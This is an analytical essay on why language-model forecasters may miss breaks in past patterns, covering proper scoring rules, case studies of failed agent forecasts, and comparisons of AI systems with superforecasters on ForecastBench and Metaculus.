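# Why language-model forecasts may degrade under non-routine conditions, and how to test for it

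## How language models forecast, and what makes conditions non-routine

To forecast with a language model, a user asks a program trained on text for the probability of a future event, or for the range in which a future number will fall. Forecasting methods are roughly of two kinds. Statistical forecasting fits a mathematical model to tables of past data, while judgmental forecasting weighs news articles, reports and experience, and until recently only people could do it. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a firm that wants to know whether a property will gain value. A statistical model can compare similar properties, but its tables don't include a news report that a nearby building has begun to tilt. A language model can read that report, and systems built on language models now rival skilled human forecasters on some public benchmarks.

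On many benchmark questions, the recent past is a good guide to the outcome. Accuracy on these questions doesn't show how well language models forecast when the past is misleading. That is easy to misjudge because forecasting gets harder for everyone under such conditions, so a drop in accuracy may not be specific to language models.

### The parts of a machine forecaster

The core of the system is the language model, a large neural network that its developers train to continue text. Its training data contain little or nothing from after a certain date, called the training cutoff. OpenAI reports a cutoff of 31 May 2024 for its model o3, which Alur and colleagues tested on events that resolved between July 2024 and June 2025. Such dates are approximate. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the date may cover only the main body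 of training text, while user feedback that developers collect later contains traces of more recent events.

Current information therefore has to come from retrieval, in which the system gives the model search results or documents before it forecasts. In the simple version, researchers fix the procedure in advance. The model writes a few queries, and the program pastes the results into the prompt. In the "agentic" version, the model chooses each query based on what the last one returned. Alur and colleagues compared the two on ForecastBench, a public set of forecasting questions. The error score (lower is better; formula below) was 0.123 without search, 0.117 with the better of two fixed procedures, and 0.114 with agentic search.

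An ordinary program runs the model and its search tool several times and combines the answers, because single runs are unstable. A run may miss a key article or settle on the wrong base rate (how often an outcome occurred in comparable past cases), and the model's output is partly random. AIA Forecaster, from Bridgewater AIA Labs, makes ten independent runs per question. A supervisor model then looks for disagreements among them and runs extra searches to settle them.

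The last step corrects for the tendency of language models to give forecasts too close to 50%. An event with a true probability of 0.85, for example, may get a forecast of 0.6. The program moves the combined forecast away from 50% by multiplying its log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), by about 1.73. A forecast of 0.70 becomes 0.81, and 0.85 becomes 0.95. On 498 ForecastBench questions, a single run scored 0.1182, the plain average of ten runs 0.1140 and the complete system 0.1076. However, the multiplier is the same for every question and, as Alur and colleagues note, it moves a forecast on the wrong side of 50% further in the wrong direction.

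### One question from wording to score

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) presents a backtest, which tests forecasters on past questions using only information that was public at the time. One of its questions is whether the Bank of Korea would hold its base rate at 2.50% on 16 July 2026. A fixed rule sets the threshold in such questions from the rate in force on the forecast date, 1 July, so the question's author cannot choose it to fit the known result.

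The model receives a prompt with the forecast date, the deadline, the question, the criteria for resolving it and some background. The prompt forbids using later events or prediction-market prices. The model may make up to 100 searches and page reads, all limited to material from before 1 July, and must return one probability with a short rationale.

The bank raised the rate, but without search the eight models in the test put the probability of a hold between 0.60 and 0.83. None put it above 0.30 when they had search.

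The usual score for such a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Here y is 0, so a forecast of 0.83 scores 0.69, a forecast of 0.60 scores 0.36 and a forecast of 0.30 scores 0.09. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so forecasts that score above 0.25 are worse than that fixed answer.

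### Why the scores reward honesty, and how they extend to numbers

Suppose an event has a true probability q and the forecaster states p. The expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster cannot change q(1 − q). The other term is zero only if p equals q, so the best strategy is to state the probability one believes. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper, and Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn against scores that look sensible but lack it. The absolute difference between p and y is one such score. For an event with a 60% chance, it gives a forecast of 60% an average penalty of 0.48 and a forecast of 100% an average penalty of only 0.40.

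Many forecasts concern a quantity and not a yes or no: next month's infections, say, or a price index. A common format is the quantile forecast, a handful of points such as p10, p50 and p90, where p90 is the value that the forecaster expects the outcome to exceed one time in ten. Pinball loss scores a single point. For a quantile at level τ (0.9 for p90), a forecast x and an outcome y, it is

τ(y − x) if y is above x, and (1 − τ)(x − y) if y is below x

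If the p90 is 200 cases, the loss is 0.9 × 50 = 45 when 250 cases occur and 0.1 × 50 = 5 when 150 occur. Raising the p90 by one case adds 0.1 to the loss if the outcome is below it and subtracts 0.9 if the outcome is above it. These effects balance when the outcome has a one in ten chance of being above the p90, so forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting the 90th percentile they actually believe. A p90 that is far too high still produces a large loss. If it is 10,000 and 150 cases occur, the loss is 985.

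To score the whole distribution, forecasters use the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z, and the term in braces is 1 once z reaches the actual outcome y and 0 before that. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, describe the CRPS as the Brier score for the question "will the outcome be at most z?", added up over every z. Suppose a forecaster puts half the probability on 100 cases and half on 200, and 100 occur. For every threshold between 100 and 200, the forecaster gave a 50% chance that the outcome would be at most that threshold, which it was, so the Brier score is 0.25. That range is 100 cases wide, so the CRPS is 25. If the upper half of the probability moves from 200 to 1,000, the CRPS rises to 225, while the Brier score on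 the single question "will there be more than 150 cases?" stays at 0.25.

CRPS also equals twice the pinball loss integrated over all quantile levels, so researchers can trace a bad score to one end of the distribution. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) ask models for five quantiles, join them into a curve to compute the CRPS, and examine the pinball loss at each quantile separately.

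### Four kinds of non-routine conditions

Conditions are non-routine when past patterns are a poor guide to what follows and a careful observer could tell this when the forecast is made. This definition covers several different situations.

One kind of non-routine condition is regime change, a shift in the process that produces the outcomes, after which relations estimated earlier no longer hold. Merrill and colleagues simulated a clear case, an epidemic that grows exponentially until a public-health intervention lowers the rate of transmission. The growth rate before the intervention is a bad basis for forecasting beyond it.

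A trend can also reverse while the process stays the same. Before the measles vaccine, cases in American states rose from a late-summer trough to a peak and fell again each season, as the virus ran short of people to infect. Merrill and colleagues discuss both situations as regime change, but a forecaster needs different information to anticipate each. Anyone who recognises the measles series can expect a turn, because earlier seasons contain one. When a series stops before the first intervention, the forecaster has no such hint in the data and has to rely on other knowledge.

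Events with few precedents are also non-routine. One ForecastBench question was whether people would widely attribute an infrastructure disaster costing over $1 billion in a G20 country to an AI cyberattack before 2025. Forecasters had no set of comparable cases from which to calculate a base rate. They could start from all cyberattacks or from all billion-dollar disasters, and their forecast would depend heavily on which they chose.

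The remaining kind of non-routine condition comes more from the forecaster than from the world. A pattern in the model's training data may have broken since the training cutoff, in a way that anyone who reads the news would know about. In August 2025, Alur and colleagues ran their system on open prediction markets with and without search. On the 64 markets that closed within days, it scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without, and the score without search was much worse than answering 50% every time would have earned. The sample is small, but the gap is very large. A recent cutoff does not remove the problem. Among the models that extrapolated the Bank of Korea's holds when they had no search tool, GPT-6 Astra has a stated cutoff of April 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 has one of June 2026.

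All of these differ from a surprising outcome, which nobody could have flagged in advance. The Bank of Korea's increase was not a surprise in this sense, because the committee's split vote, the governor's guidance and accelerating inflation were all public by 1 July. The opening weekend of Disney's live-action *Moana* was a surprise. The same backtest asked whether the film would take more than $56.6 million that weekend, and models gave this a probability between 0.72 and 0.99, with or without search. It took $43.1 million, below every published forecast. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since Wang and colleagues found that some models had read bearish forecasts and treated them as remote possibilities, but no source available beforehand pointed to a figure that low.

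Confusing non-routine conditions with surprising outcomes can lead evaluators to fault a forecaster who did nothing wrong. When a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives events a 95% chance, one in twenty will not happen, and each of those forecasts will get a Brier score of 0.9025. Anyone who looks only at cases where the usual pattern broke will therefore find very poor scores, even if the forecaster made no mistake. The label "non-routine" must depend only on what people could know at the forecast date.

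### Level persistence and trend persistence

Under non-routine conditions, a forecaster can rely on the past by assuming that either the current level or the current trend will continue. Level persistence is the error of expecting things to stay as they are when they are about to change. The models without search made this error on the Bank of Korea question. Wang and colleagues describe them as extrapolating a trend, but the trend was flat, so extrapolating it meant predicting no change.

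Trend persistence is the error of expecting growth or decline to continue when it is about to stop or reverse. Merrill and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a price series from the Brazilian hyperinflation of 1985–1989, with a minimal description of the data. The model mentioned that a currency reform could stabilise prices, continued with "But following the trend", and gave a median forecast about seven million times the eventual figure.

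Level persistence and trend persistence can produce opposite errors. If a price index has risen from 100 to 120 to 144 over two months, level persistence gives a forecast of 144 a year from now, while trend persistence, at 20% a month, gives about 1,280. The first forecast is far too low if inflation continues, and the second is far too high if a reform stops inflation next week. Instructing the model to expect more movement would reduce the first error but worsen the second. A test that averaged overshoots with undershoots could show no bias in a system that constantly made both errors.

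### Added difficulty and the forecaster's own error

A worse score under non-routine conditions does not by itself show a weakness in the forecaster. If a forecaster always gives 95% to "the pattern continues", its expected Brier score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², where p is the forecast of 0.95 and q is the true probability that the pattern continues. The first term measures the uncertainty of the event, and the second measures the forecaster's error.

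| How often the pattern continues | Expected score of the 95% forecast | Score of a perfectly calibrated forecast | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0 |
| 60% of the time | 0.3625 | 0.2400 | 0.1225 |

Between the two rows the score worsens by 0.315. Of this, 0.1925 comes from added difficulty and would also appear in a perfectly calibrated forecaster's score. The remaining 0.1225, which is (0.95 − 0.60)², comes from the forecaster's miscalibration. The same split holds for any set of forecasts. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) gives it as the variance of the outcomes among questions with the same forecast, plus the squared gap between the forecast and the actual frequency. Gneiting and Raftery point out that scores from different sets of situations reflect both how predictable the situations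 were and how well the forecaster did.

The 0.24 is the lowest expected score only for a forecaster who cannot tell the questions in the group apart. Suppose current news would divide them into two halves, one in which the pattern continues 90% of the time and one in which it continues 30% of the time. A calibrated forecaster who reads the news would score 0.15 on average. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (Catt, 2026) makes the same point about the logarithmic scoring rule, where the part of the loss that no method can remove depends on which information the forecaster has. For a language model without search, some of the apparent difficulty of a group of questions therefore comes from missing news.

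A smaller drop in accuracy also doesn't prove that a forecaster is better. A hedger who always gives 75% has an expected score of 0.0875 in the routine case and 0.2625 in the non-routine case, which is worse by only 0.175. If one question in ten is non-routine, the 95% forecaster still has the better overall score, 0.079 against 0.105. The hedger scores better once the non-routine share passes about 29%. A benchmark made up mostly of routine questions will therefore favour the confident forecaster, and the excess of 0.1225 will barely affect its average score.

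## The view that forecasters trained on the past miss breaks in the pattern

Some critics think that language models behave like the forecaster who gives 95% to "the pattern continues" whatever the conditions. One is Warren Hatch, chief executive of Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, people who have been highly accurate in forecasting tournaments. He told the New York Times in 2026 that when data are sparse and the environment is in flux, "machines are backward looking by definition". He expects humans to keep a role in forecasting under those conditions.

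Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* repeats his remark and argues that machines do well where there are abundant historical data, clear base rates and quick feedback, as with stock prices or temperatures. The firm's clients tend to ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks, where data are thin. The firm cited as evidence ForecastBench's "market questions", which come from public forecasting platforms and include more one-off events. In April 2026 superforecasters scored 80.3 on these questions and the best AI system scored 75.8, on an index where a perfect forecaster scores 100 and answering 50% every time scores 50.

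*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that by August that lead had gone and the AI system was ahead by 76.6 to 75.6. Neither result is strong evidence about forecasting under non-routine conditions, because many market questions are routine. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* itself criticizes the inclusion of a question on whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a forecaster can answer from climate data.

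People outside the forecasting business also hold this view. Tess deBlanc-Knowles, who directs technology programs at the Atlantic Council, a think tank, says in its *AI and the future* that she would not trust today's systems to forecast global affairs reliably, because human decisions drive so much of geopolitics and events often follow no predictable pattern.

The argument applies even to a very capable model. Training teaches a model which events usually follow others, and its parameters stay fixed afterwards. It then forecasts from the outcomes of similar past cases. If the process that produced those cases has stopped, their outcomes are misleading, and when data are sparse there are no new cases yet to correct the forecast. Being better at finding old cases may only make a model more confident in the wrong answer.

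The words "by definition" are too strong, though. FutureSearch's *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think* criticizes language models on similar grounds, but starts from the observation that any forecast, by a human or a machine, can depend only on information from the past. A good forecaster still has to notice when the process behind a pattern has stopped.

### The Lucas critique and non-stationary markets

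The economist Robert Lucas made the general argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). Governments at the time used large statistical models to predict the effects of new policies. Economists had used past data to estimate the relations in these models, such as how much households spend out of each extra dollar of income. Lucas objected that such relations depend on people's expectations, which depend on the policy in force. A new policy therefore changes relations that the model treats as fixed.

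Suppose workers ask for raises that match the inflation they expect. Under the central bank's old policy, 10% inflation in one year was usually followed by 9% in the next, so an economist who estimates raises from the previous year's inflation gets a coefficient of 0.9. The bank then promises to bring inflation back to 2% within a year, however high it is, and workers believe it. After a year of 10% inflation, the old equation predicts raises of 9%, but workers ask for 2%. Thirty more years of data from before the promise would make the estimate of 0.9 more precise without correcting this error.

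Lucas's remedy was to model people's aims and constraints, which stay the same when policy changes, and predict their new behaviour from those. His critique therefore applies to forecasters who extrapolate a relation without asking why it held. A language model can in principle use such reasons in a forecast, because the text it draws on describes what governments, voters and firms want. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, reports that agents can fail to do so. In the errors it analysed, agents listed the facts accurately but didn't account for why a politician would act now, even when their own research mentioned the deadline that forced the decision.

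In finance, the argument concerns non-stationary data, whose statistical patterns change over time. A 2025 article in the trade publication Risk.net, *Why know-it-all LLMs make second-rate forecasters*, collected the case against language models. In it, Alexander Denev of Turnleaf Analytics, which forecasts inflation, says the models train on as much old data as possible, some of it no longer relevant, and "can't really adapt". Language changes slowly, so old text remains a good guide to it, but US tariffs can change market behavior overnight. Denev argues that a model with few parameters adjusts faster. If gold stocks jump because investors fear inflation, a small model that uses gold stocks and a few other data series will soon pick up the change.

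Denev says language models made very large errors when his firm compared them with its own simpler models at forecasting inflation, but he gives no figures. The article also cites a study from the universities of Virginia and Washington in which forecasting models did just as well without their language-model component.

These experiments concern models that continue a series of numbers. A forecaster that retrieves news doesn't need new parameters to take a new tariff into account, because the announcement is in its prompt. For such a forecaster, the finance argument holds only if the model still gives the old pattern too much weight with the news in its prompt. Some investors check whether old patterns still apply. Jeff Shen of the asset manager BlackRock says his firm measures how much today's market differs from past periods across 300 variables, and updates its models' parameters accordingly.

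### Anchoring on base rates

A base rate is a good guide only while the process that produced it continues. Let s be the probability that the process is still running, r the chance of the event if it is, and r₀ the chance if it is not. The forecast should then be

p = s·r + (1 − s)·r₀

A forecaster who anchors on the base rate reports r, which is the same as setting s to 1. FutureSearch describes three forecasts of this kind by agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The questions come from BTF-2, a set of 1,417 questions on past events introduced in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz et al., 2026).

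One question was whether the Council of the European Union would amend its nuclear sanctions on Iran again between 15 October and 31 December 2025. The Council had amended them in February, April, July and September. The agent gave a probability of 95% in each of two runs. The Council adopted no qualifying act in that period, and the next one came in March 2026.

The amendments stopped because the September package was a comprehensive overhaul, after which nothing required further action that year. The Council had timed the package to a legal deadline in mid-October, and according to FutureSearch the earlier acts of 2025 had been building towards it. The reason for the pause was public in October, and the agent's research contained all of this information. The agent named the package, identified the deadline as the driver, and noted that the package was comprehensive, "potentially reducing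 the immediate need for further action". It then dismissed this point because a pause of several months "contradicts established patterns".

Suppose the chance of another act was 97% if the old rhythm continued and 10% if it had ended. Under the formula, a 95% forecast would then require the agent to be about 98% sure that the rhythm continued, which is an extreme conclusion. If it had thought the package equally likely to have ended the rhythm or not, it would have forecast about 54%. Even if the rhythm was intact, 95% would have been hard to justify, because four acts give only three intervals. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to a short record, gives an 80% chance of another success after three out of three.

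This was level persistence, since the agent expected the steady pace of amendments to continue. The second run also shows that averaging runs doesn't remove an error they all share.

The Argentine peso was a case of trend persistence. The agent was asked whether the official exchange rate would fall by at least 8% between 15 October and 31 December 2025. The peso had lost 6.5% in five days, and the agent extrapolated the fall to reach a probability of 85%. In its rationale, the agent mentioned that a midterm election was six days away and that the incumbent was leading. A good result for a government usually strengthens an emerging-market currency. The election went as predicted, the peso rose about 10% the next day, and its loss by 31 December was about 5%.

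FutureSearch criticizes the agent for treating a panic-driven movement as a stable baseline. However, nobody knew the election result in advance, so a good forecast would not have been close to zero. Suppose the government had a 65% chance of a good result, and the peso's chance of ending the year 8% down was 25% after a good result and 95% after a bad one. The combined forecast is then about 50%. On these numbers, the agent's mistake was to ignore how much the outcome depended on the coming election.

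The remaining question was whether New York's 2025 mayoral election would reach 1.3 million ballots. No mayoral general election had done so since 2001, and the agent gave a probability of 25%. About 2.2 million people voted. Turnout had stayed below 1.3 million during a period of uncompetitive general elections, in a city whose closed primaries shut out about 1.4 million voters. In 2025 an independent candidate was trying to mobilise those voters, and turnout in the primary had already matched that of recent general elections. The agent's forecast was too low because it again relied on level persistence.

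### The instruction to favour the status quo

Developers may also strengthen persistence through the prompt. From January to April 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus ran 65 of its own bots in a tournament, each with a different model or search method but the same prompt. In the prompt for yes-or-no questions, Metaculus asks the model to write down the time left, the outcome if nothing changed, and a scenario for each answer. It then adds that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome", because the world mostly changes slowly.

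On most questions this is sensible advice. In that tournament 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved No, and No often means that nothing changed. A forecaster who answered 33% every time would have had a Brier score of about 0.22, compared with 0.25 for answering 50%. The advice makes forecasts less accurate when the status quo is about to end, and later steps can increase the error. For example, the correction in AIA Forecaster that moves forecasts away from 50% would have turned the 25% forecast for New York's turnout into 13% and raised the Brier score from 0.56 to 0.76.

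However, the status quo and the established pattern can imply opposite forecasts. The table's last column gives the answer if the law and the exchange rate stay as they were on the forecast date and turnout stays as it was at the last election.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score | Error | Answer if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the EU amend its Iran sanctions again? | 95% | No | 0.90 | Level persistence, in the pace of amendments | No |
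| Will the peso fall by at least 8%? | 85% | No | 0.72 | Trend persistence | No |
| Will turnout in New York reach 1.3 million? | 25% | Yes | 0.56 | Level persistence | No |

More weight on this kind of status quo would have improved the sanctions and peso forecasts and made only the turnout forecast worse. The sanctions agent treated the habit of amending the law as the status quo, but it could equally have started from the law as it stood, and an instruction to favour the status quo does not specify which to use.

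The tournament can't show how the sentence affects accuracy, because all of Metaculus's bots received it. Researchers would have to run the same model with and without the sentence and compare its accuracy separately for routine and non-routine questions.

### Market prices and the Federal Reserve

A forecaster can also start from a market price, as models on ForecastBench often do. Prices reflect current news, so a model that follows them will pick up a break in the pattern that traders have noticed. It will also repeat the traders' mistakes, and Good Judgment's main evidence is about this weakness.

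The evidence comes from interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve. Good Judgment reports that the Financial Times compared an AI forecasting system, the market and superforecasters in a backtest that began with November 2024 and controlled for the model's training cutoff. The system did as well as the market but no better. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) gives the same result for AI systems on rate decisions. In its rationale for the April 2026 meeting, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A week before the September 2025 meeting, it had listed as its starting points CME FedWatch, which derives probabilities from futures prices, and the prediction market Polymarket. The newspaper concluded that the system could not yet judge where the market was wrong.

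Superforecasters have done better than the market on these decisions. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* reports that the Financial Times journalist Joel Suss found them 30% more accurate on average than futures in 2024–2025, and its *Monetary Policy Radar* quotes him as saying that they were also ahead in 2023. Before the September 2025 cut, their forecast stayed at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system dipped below 90% before catching up.

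The September example is weak evidence of a missed break. The Federal Reserve had left rates unchanged at five meetings in a row, so the cut ended a pattern, and the AI system gave it a high probability. The Brier score would have been 0.014 for a forecast of 88%, 0.006 for 92% and 0 for the superforecasters' 100%. The system's lower figure also shows that it was not simply copying the market. The Federal Reserve schedules eight meetings a year, so the whole backtest can contain little more than a dozen decisions.

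Good Judgment's other example is the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. Futures prices swung sharply towards implying that the Federal Reserve would not raise rates again. Superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts, because the Federal Reserve had signalled nothing, and they were right. Good Judgment argues that an AI system anchored to market trackers could not have done the same, because its forecasts move with the market.

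That is an inference about what such a system would have done, since no AI system took part. It also concerns a different error from the one Hatch describes. In March 2023, traders believed that the collapse had broken the pattern of rate increases, but the pattern continued, so a forecaster who looked only at the past would have done well. The sanctions agent made the opposite mistake and expected a pattern to continue after it had ended. Correcting for either mistake could make the other more common.

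Market prices have also predicted unusual moves. In September 2024 the Federal Reserve cut rates by half a percentage point, more than many forecasters expected. Fortune (2026) reports that the prediction market Kalshi gave more weight to a cut of that size while other forecasters were divided, and that much of its advantage in one study came from this meeting. According to National Law Review's *Federal Reserve Researchers Find Prediction Markets Deliver Forecasting Value*, Federal Reserve staff found that prediction-market prices had indicated the correct outcome the day before every meeting since 2022. These include the one twelve days after Silicon Valley Bank failed, when the Federal Reserve raised rates. A model that followed the market would therefore have had the right answer by the day before that meeting, whatever it had forecast in the days after the collapse.

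### Objections

FutureSearch found its three cases while looking through failed forecasts, so they don't show how common the error is. The company says it has more often seen models put too much trust in old patterns than too little, but it gives no count. It has also found errors that could have the opposite effect. For example, agents tend to treat public statements as settled commitments, which could lead them to expect changes that politicians announce but never make.

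Another objection is that the Lucas critique also applies to people. Lucas was criticizing human economists, and many human forecasters would be tempted to rely on a 24-year ceiling on turnout. FutureSearch doubts that any human would have reasoned as the sanctions agent did, but it reports no human forecasts on the three questions. People also rely on market prices. Dominus notes that superforecasters, too, saw the market price on ForecastBench's market questions, and one of them wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right.

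The firms that make these arguments have a commercial interest in forecasting. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, and Denev's firm sells forecasts from its own models. FutureSearch sells access to an AI forecaster and, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports, bets on that system's forecasts. It therefore has no interest in showing that AI forecasting fails, but it benefits if ordinary agents look worse than its own product. The company has published the BTF-2 questions with outcomes and research, so others can run their own agents on them.

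The most serious problem for Hatch's version is that models can respond to a break when they read about it, which a machine that was backward looking by definition could not do. All eight models responded this way on the Bank of Korea question once they could search.

The sanctions and peso cases support the narrower claim that an agent can mention the fact that should change its forecast and still give it too little weight. The Korean news pointed directly to a rate rise, whereas the EU agent had to infer that the Council had no reason to act again because the package had served its purpose. Models may follow a break that the news describes but miss one that they have to infer. So few questions can't establish that, but if it is true, better search alone would not fix the problem, because the sanctions agent had already found the information it needed.

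## The view that the weakness is shared with humans and shrinking

Defenders of AI forecasting reply that people also miss breaks in a pattern, and that machines have almost caught up with people in direct comparisons. One defender writes the newsletter Telling the Future (2026) and works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters. In 2025 he thought language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, and he has since changed his mind. He grants that AI agents sometimes misapply probability, trust their own reasoning too much and miss connections, but says human forecasters have the same problems.

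In his view, AI's main advantage is that an agent can support almost every part of a forecast with historical base rates and detailed analysis, which people rarely have time to do. That helps most when base rates are a good guide. The available comparisons provide less evidence on whether machines also match human forecasters when base rates mislead.

### ForecastBench and the finding of likely parity

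ForecastBench is the main source of comparisons between AI systems and superforecasters. Each round has 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program writes by filling templates with regularly updated data, such as stock prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. The other half are market questions, taken from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The systems answer before the outcomes are known, so no system can have trained on them, as the research group Epoch AI points out.

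Earlier claims that AI had matched human forecasters often came from backtests, and *AI forecasting in 2026* does not accept them as conclusive. In one such test, on 177 past Metaculus questions, a language model had a Brier score of 0.0934 and the human crowd 0.0952. The researchers had rescaled the model's probabilities, but not the crowd's, to improve calibration. Without the rescaling, the model scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd's score. The model may also have seen articles published after the forecast date, because search engines sometimes misdate pages.

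In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on live questions. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent material on each, and combines forecasts from several models. A test of whether its accuracy equalled the superforecasters' gave a p-value of 0.41, and the p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results are compatible with equal accuracy but do not prove it, because a test with wide uncertainty can also miss a real difference.

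AI systems had already matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. The institute considers this less impressive because such questions reward looking up data and working out base rates. It argues that market questions often require judgment about "novel, one-off events". In July, Cassi's system became the first AI system that the institute named as ranking above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. If the institute is right about what these questions require, the result is evidence against Hatch's claim that machines fall behind when data are sparse.

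The lead is very small, however. Dominus read the benchmark's code and found that the market score for each question is the forecaster's Brier score minus the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. A negative average means that the forecaster was more accurate than the market. The average was −0.0220 for Cassi's system (95% interval −0.0403 to −0.0055) and −0.0173 for the superforecasters (−0.0354 to −0.0016). The two intervals overlap almost completely.

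### Bots against professionals on Metaculus

Metaculus has run a more direct comparison, in which ten professional forecasters with strong records answer some of the same questions as the bots. It picks the bot team by scores on the other questions, so that a bot cannot get onto the team through lucky guesses on the shared ones. It then combines the forecasts within each team. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the professionals is

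100 × ln(b / h)

where b and h are the probabilities that the bot team and the human team gave to the actual outcome. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means that the humans did better. Metaculus reports these averages:

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
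| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

The bots would average −20 if they gave the actual outcome 41% whenever the professionals gave it 50%. To average −1.25, they would have to give it more than 49%. The improvement came in a single tournament, after four that showed no steady trend. Still, the intervals for Q2 2025 and spring 2026 are far apart, so luck alone is unlikely to explain it.

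The professionals did better on 64% of the 99 questions in spring 2026, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins, which brought the average close to zero. The bots may have hedged more. Suppose the professionals give a 95% chance that a pattern continues and the bots give 90%. If it continues, the bots lose 5 points, and if it breaks, they gain 69. A team that hedged this way would lose most questions narrowly and win a few by a lot. If the bots were overconfident in old patterns, as critics say, they would instead occasionally lose by a lot. Metaculus does not say which questions produced the large bot wins, so those wins may have had nothing to do with broken patterns.

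The bots did slightly better than the professionals on questions about quantities (3.47 points) and slightly worse on yes-or-no questions (−2.51), but Metaculus warns that these samples are small. The numeric result also leaves out some very bad forecasts. Metaculus sets a range for each numeric question and rejects any forecast, from a bot or a human, that puts almost no probability inside it. If a bot extrapolated a price rise far beyond any plausible value, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with Brazilian inflation, its forecast might therefore have been rejected rather than scored badly.

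The near-tie was between teams. Individually, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the tournament. Metaculus considers the team comparison more reliable, because luck can easily move one person or bot up or down a long ranking.

AI systems then did well in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to anyone. Hindustan Times reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI won the Cup for the first time, and that other AIs came second and fifth. One developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 building the winner. In the spring Cup, humans had come first and second, and a Preseen bot third. According to Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Metaculus forecasters had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup.

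The Cup is weaker evidence than the comparison with professionals. The spring edition had only about fifty questions, and its human entrants are not necessarily the best in the world. Rankings also change a lot between seasons. A Preseen bot that had reached the top ten in spring was in 40th place partway through the summer. Telling the Future, whose writer's own company did well in the spring, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

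### Objections to the parity finding, and replies

Good Judgment objects that ForecastBench compares improving AI systems with people who last took part in 2024. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered once, on 21 July 2024, and the AI systems have since answered different questions. The two groups can be compared only by how much each beat the market on its own questions. Dominus checked whether the superforecasters happened to get questions on which the market was easier to beat. Adjusting for this moved their score from −0.0173 to −0.0179, a negligible change.

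No adjustment can show how well superforecasters would do now, with two more years of practice and AI tools of their own. The Forecasting Research Institute has promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but had apparently published no results by early December. The Metaculus tournament avoids this problem because professionals and bots answered the same questions in the same weeks. Good Judgment itself praised Metaculus for keeping its human benchmark fresh and noted that the professionals had led every competition "by a large margin", though that margin was almost gone in spring 2026.

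The published scores can also give a false impression of human decline. ForecastBench converts market scores to its 100-point index using the market's average error across all resolved questions. That average rose by 37% between April and August 2026 as harder questions resolved. The superforecasters' index score therefore fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although none of their forecasts had changed.

Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone. It cites randomized trials in which teams of forecasters consistently beat individuals, and says that discussion and updating are essential to the method. A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* partly answers this objection. The benchmark uses the median of the superforecasters' answers, which is usually more accurate than any one person's, so the human side already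 has some of the advantage of a group. The Metaculus professionals had more of that advantage, since they could see and discuss each other's forecasts. They also had three days for each question, while the bots had an hour and a half. The Cup also rewards updating, because points depend on how long a forecaster stays close to the right answer. Nobody has yet tested a team of superforecasters, working in their usual way, against the best AI systems on a broad set of questions.

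The objection that many market questions are routine is harder to answer. Dominus found that half of all market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so traders considered them almost settled. The institute says that market questions "often" need judgment about novel events. That may be true, but it doesn't say how many do, and without that count, a lead on market questions can't show how well a system handles novel events.

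Finally, models can copy the market price. ForecastBench shows forecasters the price from ten days before the forecasts are due, and Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. The benchmark's own test models score 68.1 on the 100-point index with the price in the prompt and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than answering 50% every time. Submitting the price unchanged would score 70.9. These models therefore get nearly all of their accuracy on market questions from the price, and their changes to it make the forecasts less accurate.

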